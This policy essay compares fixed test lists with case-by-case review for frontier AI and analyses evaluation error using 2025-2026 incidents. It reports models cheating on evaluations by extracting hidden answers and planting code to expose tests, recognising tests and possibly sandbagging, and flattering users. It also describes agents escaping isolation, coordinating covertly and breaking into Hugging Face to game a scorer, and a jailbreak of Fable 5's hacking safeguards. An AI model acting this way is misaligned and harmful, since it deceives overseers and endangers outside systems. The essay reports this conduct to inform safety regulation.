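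Illinois has gone further by requiring an audit, but the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that no infrastructure exists to do such audits reliably. The requirement doesn't start until 2028, which allows time to build some. The objection applies equally to voluntary audits, so if the science is too immature for official tests, it is also too immature for private audits to be of much use yet.

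### Whether developers restrain themselves

In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) urges AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies instead of passing the problem to politicians. Two decisions in 2026 give conflicting evidence about whether they will.

In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its own tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. No law specified the test or the result that should stop the release. A list of chemistry and hacking tests might well have missed the problem, so the episode supports the view that developers can find and act on dangers that legislators have not listed.

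Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version drops that commitment when the company has no significant lead over its competitors, and relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and that is when the public most needs one of them to stop.

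State law would not prevent a developer from weakening its safety commitments. In California, a large developer may weaken the framework it publishes under SB 53 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers and journalists can then object, but the attorney general can enforce only the commitments that remain in the framework.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold its model back, because few businesses want an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. But a model that obeys its users perfectly could sell very well, even if it would help a few of them attack a power grid. Its developer would lose far more by withholding it than OpenAI did, and most of the people at risk would not be its customers.

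## How reliable the evaluations are that either system would use

Fixed lists and case-by-case approval would use much the same tests, so a misleading result would affect both the official who compares it with a pass mark and the reviewer who reads it in a safety case. Researchers have measured several sources of error in these tests, some large enough to reverse a release decision.

### Small numbers of runs

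A language model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators repeat a test and count the successes. On long tests, the number of successes is usually small. UK AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (a version of the model saved later in its development) completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

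Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the later version is twice as good. AISI gave no margins of error, but the standard formula gives a 95% interval for the true success rate of about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four. AISI had better evidence of an improvement from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, where the later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never did.

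A record of complete failure leaves doubt too, as with Larch's 30 failed break-ins, and the doubt grows as the number of attempts falls. If a model fails all n attempts, the highest success rate that fits the result at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true success rate is still about 26%. The limit falls below 5% only after 59 failures in a row, or after 93 attempts if the model succeeds once. This uncertainty matters because an attacker can keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time, but someone who used it once against each of 20 similar networks could expect to break into two.

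Suppose a list lets Larch pass if it completes the attack fewer than five times in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 45%, it will pass about half the time. If its developer can run the whole test twice and submit the lower score, Larch will pass about three times in four. A list therefore has to fix the number of runs and require the developer to report all of them.

Running the same tasks more times does not make up for having too few different tasks. AISI had only two test networks, and its suite of narrower hacking tasks contained six that would take an expert eight hours or more. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there may not succeed against a well-protected company.

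The evaluator's limit on how much text a model can read and write also affects the result, so a low score may mean only that the evaluator stopped too soon. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. On the narrower tasks, AISI set a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under this cap, but it solved the sixth every time only when AISI removed the cap.

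### Time horizons and cheating

METR, one of the evaluators that OpenAI named in November, sums up a model's ability to work alone in a single figure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred software tasks and pays skilled people to attempt most of them, to find out how long each one takes. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

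P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. If Larch had a horizon of eight hours and b were 1, it would succeed at 50% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

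In June 2026 METR tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it planted code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to score it. The result of the evaluation depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts (METR, 2026).

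| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

No choice is obviously right. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a way around the rules is also a skill that worries evaluators. When METR left the attempts out, it had no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Under a law with a 50-hour limit, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed by the usual rule and failed by the other two.

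METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Even without cheating, a suite of tasks stops measuring models' abilities well when they can solve nearly all of it. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called its enlarged suite "nearly saturated". At about that time, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR later labelled all figures above 16 hours unreliable.

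In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will be able to finish month-long tasks in about seven months, and METR will probably need harder tasks again.

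### Faulty tests

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. In 2024, OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, after three engineers had checked each candidate problem. Most developers reported scores on it for a year and a half. OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons.

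OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the scoring program required a detail that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct answers. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, and the best models were already scoring 80.9%, so mistakes in the test may account for much of the remaining gap.

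OpenAI also found the opposite error, which inflates scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce official solutions or exact details of some problems, which had evidently been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI judged almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review with AI agents found 200 of the 731 public problems broken, while a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The best score had reached 80.3%, so if about 70% of the problems were sound, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken problems had tests so loose that incomplete work could pass. The Decoder's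 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These are tests of programming skill, but OpenAI uses such measures when making decisions under its Preparedness Framework. A secret test of dangerous knowledge would be harder to copy but could contain just as many mistakes.

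### From a test score to real harm

A sound test can still measure the wrong thing. AI models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks, which suggests they could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on harmless tasks that resembled the steps needed to make a virus.

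In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners may not have been able to spot the mistakes.

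The models may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and got further through almost every procedure. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models are now more than a year old, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and someone with more training might gain more.

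So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a law let a model pass whenever a trial found no statistically significant uplift, a model that doubled the odds would pass a trial like this about two times in three, and a developer would have a reason to keep its trials small. By a standard formula, raising the chance of detection to 90% would take about 450 people in each group.

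A better rule would make the developer show that any uplift is below a stated limit. If the limit were a doubling, the models in this trial would have failed, because the interval reaches 2.62. The developer would then want a large trial, since more participants would narrow the interval.

Software tests may also overstate what models can do at work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that, according to internal OpenAI figures, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These results are far below what a time horizon of a week would imply. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the figures do not measure ability alone.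 But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show a growing gap between benchmarks and real work.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because a program must be able to score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the tasks as contrived and the times for humans as based on a small and biased sample. The November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

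If these critics are right, a pass mark based on benchmarks will hold back some models that pose little danger. That may be acceptable in a quick first screen, but it makes the pass mark a weak basis for refusing a release.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, might behave better than it would in ordinary use or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. Either could make the model appear safer than it is.

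In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

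The study measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model might never consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, or might recognise a test and behave no differently. It might also answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not test for. The scores also depend on the method. They varied partly with which model had produced the real-use records, and questions that worked well for one model could do much worse on another.

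Evaluators can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks very rarely but calls this a lower bound, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The rate varies widely between models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

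A good result on a test of a model's conduct is hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had evidently been able to catch it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle whether a model has learned this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A simple pass mark is therefore poorly suited to tests of conduct, at least for now.

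### Progress towards common methods

Shared methods would remove some of these errors, but most of the work is at an early stage. NIST published draft practices for automated benchmarks in January 2026, ten months before its draft on uplift trials. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they drew out the model's best performance, and what human results they compared that performance with. A reader could then judge the test, but STREAM does not set a level of danger that should stop a release.

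The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for how companies manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't specify how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17025, may be more useful. It covers testing laboratories of all kinds and requires them to estimate the uncertainty of their measurements. To declare that a product meets a limit, a laboratory must also have a rule for accounting for that uncertainty. An accredited laboratory that scored Larch would need such a rule for each test, and evaluators have not yet agreed on any.

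There has been more progress on shared software. AISI gives away Inspect, the program it uses to run its tests, and EvalDetectBench works with any test written for Inspect. This makes results easier to reproduce, but someone still has to choose the token budget, the number of runs and how to treat cheating.

### Errors under a pass mark and under review

A fixed list can specify those choices. It can also require the upper end of the interval, and not just the score, to fall below the pass mark. Developers and critics can then see how officials reached a result and dispute the method. But officials have to apply the rule even after a test is known to be faulty. If a law had named SWE-bench Verified and legislators had then followed OpenAI's advice to replace it, they would have had to amend the law again within months.

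A reviewer can set aside an unreliable number, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and look at other evidence. For Larch, this might include an uplift trial, the company's monitoring records and its experience with earlier models. Several kinds of evidence are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they fail because the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, three tests are little better than one. The reviewer may not know whether the errors are independent.

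A reviewer's judgement is also harder for outsiders to check. METR's conclusion relied partly on scores from OpenAI, whose legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says OpenAI's review did not alter its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR did publish all three time horizons, so readers can see how uncertain it was. An agency that announced only its decision would hide that uncertainty, so a law on case-by-case approval should require reviewers to publish their margins of error and their reasons for disregarding a result.

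## How each approach deals with capabilities nobody listed

Even an accurate test detects only the danger its designers had in mind. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest how a closed list of tests, an open review and a duty to look for further risks, like the one in the EU code, would each have handled an unexpected problem. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the developers, who wrote their accounts after learning what had gone wrong.

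### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release. Automated tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. Experts also talked with the model, and a small group of users tried it and seemed to like it.

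None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the experts reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the good scores and the users' reactions. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see this was a mistake, and it took about another day to restore the earlier version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

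The trial with users was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judged it by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a reward in training. A model that had learned to please people in training would also do well in the trial.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. Its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, included results from a sycophancy test. In October, six months after the faulty update, OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for future models would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm.

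A closed list would almost certainly have missed the problem. Legislators were thinking about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A law also might not have required any tests for an update that OpenAI expected to be subtle. A duty to look for further risks would have been more likely to catch the problem, since OpenAI's own researchers had already identified the subject.

An open review could have worked if the reviewer had read the experts' comments and trusted them over the scores. But some of the experts were more concerned about tone and style than about danger, and their unease looks like a clear warning only in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. A reviewer who blocked every model that felt slightly off might block many good ones.

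### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

Hacking was already on most lists of AI risks when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but the model's skill at it was a surprise. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had described only a month earlier as much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment with known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

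Mythos Preview could solve most of Anthropic's existing tests, so a small team spent several weeks having it search real software for unreported flaws. This was a harder test, and the model could not pass it just by remembering published answers. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. Anthropic then limited the first release to companies and open-source developers who could use the model to repair important software.

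Official testers had been replacing their tests too. Since 2023, AISI had moved from asking models questions to giving them capture-the-flag exercises, and then to testing them on simulated networks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI concluded that simulated networks without defenders would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

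*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public benchmark for exploit development was hard enough when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. About six weeks later, two such benchmarks were available. In one, ExploitGym, a model gets up to two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

A closed list with a hacking test and a pass mark would probably have stopped Mythos Preview. But an easy test might also have stopped several weaker models, giving officials little reason to treat Mythos Preview differently. An open review would have let officials ask for harder tests and approve a limited release, much as Anthropic did without being legally required to. The case is encouraging but may not be typical, because a developer that searched just as hard and missed something would have had no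 discovery to publish.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A more serious surprise came in July 2026, when OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the AI agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got past the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

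The agents had also found a way to work together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent acted as a coordinator. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. A few agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

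Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They did not assess the company's safeguards or its response, and they had to rely for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest mainly to the research model.

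Testing one agent at a time probably would not have revealed this behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that exchanged messages were a small minority, and most of them joined a discussion that others had already started. Even if 6% of agents would have joined, each deciding independently, more than half of all ten-run tests would include none of them.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, however. Its technical report dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one asked others for a missing file. Around 26 May an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June security staff traced an alert to the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed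 the tests two days later, and the attack began on 11 July. OpenAI detected its agents' part in it only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

A test was therefore not the only missing safeguard. People had seen the new behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July repairs did not understand what the messages meant. A request for a missing file must have looked fairly harmless in May. The incident surprised even one of the investigators (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI refined the monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

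A closed list of tests before release would not have helped. If it had included ExploitGym, it would have required the test that went wrong. A review before release would not have examined the research model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Requiring the company to look for new risks in its internal models and report them to someone outside would have had the best chance of working. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have access to internal systems, though it would still have had to recognise the significance of the messages in May or June.

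OpenAI has since created a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of the original when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its public products. A regulator that adopted this test would have to specify the conditions, or a developer could choose ones that made its model look safer. OpenAI also plans to test models that it uses only internally and to audit for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

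### How far a list falls behind

For abilities that improve steadily, it is possible to estimate how outdated a list will become. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every D months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/D)

Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. The table shows the growth between one edition of a list and the next, and how much it depends on that estimate.

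| Time between revisions | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 64 times | 102 times |

If the best models can finish eight-hour tasks when officials publish a list, and that length doubles every four months, new models could finish 64-hour tasks a year later and 512-hour tasks, about 13 working weeks, after two years. Drafting time puts the list further behind the models. China has allowed 18 months for its standard on AI agents, and at that rate task length would grow about 23-fold in that time.

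Officials can plan for some of this growth. They could include tasks eight times as long as any current model can finish, or promise to add harder ones once a model solves 80% of the test. An outdated test of a dangerous capability tends to be too strict, since more and more models exceed the limit. Outdated safeguard tests are more dangerous because a model may pass them by resisting last year's jailbreaks but still be vulnerable to this year's.

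The calculation does not predict new kinds of risk. An eightfold rise in task length does not mean eight times as many risks, or eight times as much danger from the known ones. Revising a list every month would not have added a sycophancy test before anyone thought it was needed. However, longer work can make unfamiliar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised discussion when they were allowed to reason for longer, although nobody could have predicted that discussion from a chart of task lengths.

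### Special conditions and the Boeing 787 battery

The FAA can use special conditions to supplement its fixed list of safety standards when a design has something new, without rewriting the rules for every aircraft. Under 14 CFR 21.16, these conditions apply to "novel or unusual" design features and must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. Manufacturers must comply with them just as they must comply with the ordinary rules.

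The Boeing 787 used large lithium-ion batteries, which store a lot of energy for their weight but can overheat and burn. The FAA had written its battery rules for older types, so in October 2007 it issued nine special conditions. One required a design that prevented uncontrolled, self-sustaining rises in temperature or pressure, and another required protection against the heat from a short circuit in a single cell. The FAA had therefore identified the danger four years before the aircraft first carried passengers.

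Boeing still had to show that the battery met the conditions. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would release smoke but not start a fire or spread to other cells. It based this assumption partly on a 2006 test in which engineers drove a nail into a cell of a development battery, which smoked but did not burn. Boeing estimated that a battery would release smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and the FAA certified the aircraft in August 2011.

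On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the American 787s that day, and regulators elsewhere did the same. The worldwide fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Boeing's estimate implied at most 0.01 such events in that time, so the two that occurred were at least 200 times the expected number.

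The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire and concluded in 2014 that a short circuit in one battery cell had spread to its neighbours. It faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission. It also considered the certification tests inadequate, partly because no standard test reproduced the conditions of a battery installed in a working aircraft. An industry committee had published more demanding tests in March 2008, but the FAA had already issued its special conditions and did not require Boeing to use the newer tests. The board recommended that the FAA consult independent experts early whenever a manufacturer introduces new technology.

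The FAA recognised the new danger and asked about it, but accepted an answer that relied on an untested assumption. An AI regulator could do the same if it required a test for a new capability and then let the developer assume that the worst case would not happen.

Investigators never fully established what had caused the short circuits, but Boeing was able to design a repair without knowing. It put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that would contain a fire and vent smoke outside the aircraft. The 787 returned to service after about three months. In January 2014 a cell failed in another parked 787, near Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the box. If nobody fully understands an AI model's behaviour, a reviewer might similarly limit the systems it can reach, as well as ask for more tests.

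Special conditions for AI would also need a broader trigger than those for aircraft. Boeing chose to use lithium-ion batteries and could tell the FAA, whereas Anthropic did not set out to give Mythos Preview its hacking skills. A surprising test result should therefore be enough to trigger them, as should a new design feature. In OpenAI's case, a design feature might have been enough, because the company had trained its models to work in groups and believes the unauthorised messages grew out of that training. If Larch's developer had trained it the same way, a reviewer could ask for a test with several hundred copies running at once, though few people would have suggested such a test in April 2026.

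### Other ways to add tests

A law can require new tests when a model changes, but a trigger based on training computation would probably have missed the April update to GPT-4o, which changed a model already in use. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and full testing each time would have been expensive. It would be cheaper to give the old and new versions the same few thousand ordinary requests and test further if their answers differed noticeably. The comparison should use the finished update, because OpenAI thinks the April changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

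A law could reserve part of every evaluation for open-ended exploration, to find risks that no trigger anticipates. It might require 200 hours of testing, with no predetermined tasks, by people who did not help build the model. Developers would be treated less equally, since one team of testers may be more skilled or luckier than another, and finding nothing would prove little. The law would also have to ensure that someone acted on the results. GPT-4o's testers explored the model freely, but OpenAI could release it without resolving their doubts. Having to answer each serious doubt in writing would at least have made the company explain why it trusted the scores more.

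A sunset date removes a test from the list unless officials renew it. This prevents useless benchmarks from staying on the list by default, but if officials miss the deadline, a risk could be left without a test. The law could avoid this by keeping the risk on the list and letting an independent evaluator choose a temporary test. Approvals could also expire. If Larch's approval lasted a year, its developer would then have to run the current tests, including any that officials had added since Larch's release.

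Some problems are too rare to find before release. If a harmful pattern occurs once in a million conversations, testers would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would occur about 500 times a week. Monitoring after release can therefore find problems that no reasonable amount of testing would, provided someone recognises the pattern. It helps most when the developer can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

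Each serious incident should also lead officials to consider a new test. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of what caused an incident and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A regulator could use the early findings to write a temporary test within a month, then revise or drop it when the full investigation ended.

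## Discretion, delay and the capacity of reviewers

Reviewers have to decide when a surprising result calls for more tests, and someone has to run those tests in time. Reviewers with open-ended power may decide unfairly or too slowly, or lack the staff to decide well. American officials have been reviewing frontier models since June 2026 under rules they have mostly kept private, and their record is the best available evidence on these concerns.

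### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access.

The benchmark assesses a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. Only cyber capability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

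Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered before giving the government 30 days of early access. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model next. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days and that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can release its model even if the evaluators have not finished after 30 days, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a participating developer that thinks officials have misjudged its model cannot use the order to sue them.

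### How officials have carried out the order

The agencies finished the framework by 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the process could therefore face a difficult choice about whether to opt in. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports critics' fear that the secrecy gives some companies a head start. Few small developers are likely to build a covered model soon, but they cannot easily check whether a model is covered because the threshold is also classified.

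Reviews went on informally while the agencies wrote the framework. De Mooy describes two weeks in which OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a limited group, and notes that the government had not published its criteria for approving organisations for early access.

The government has also disclosed less about its own testing. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed another report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, which a White House official attributed to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) quotes critics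 who fear that politics could influence the centre's findings. Others told the AP that working closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Outsiders can't judge who is right without the centre's public reports.

By then the administration was also relying more on the companies themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the September accord as a shift from the government scrutiny in the June order to what Trump called "self-policing".

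### The suspension of Fable 5

The most important test of official discretion came ten days after Trump signed the order, when officials used a power that did not come from it. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend software.

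Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

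Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials that week. Sexton adds that the officials who heard about the jailbreak had not been involved in the earlier evaluations.

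At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

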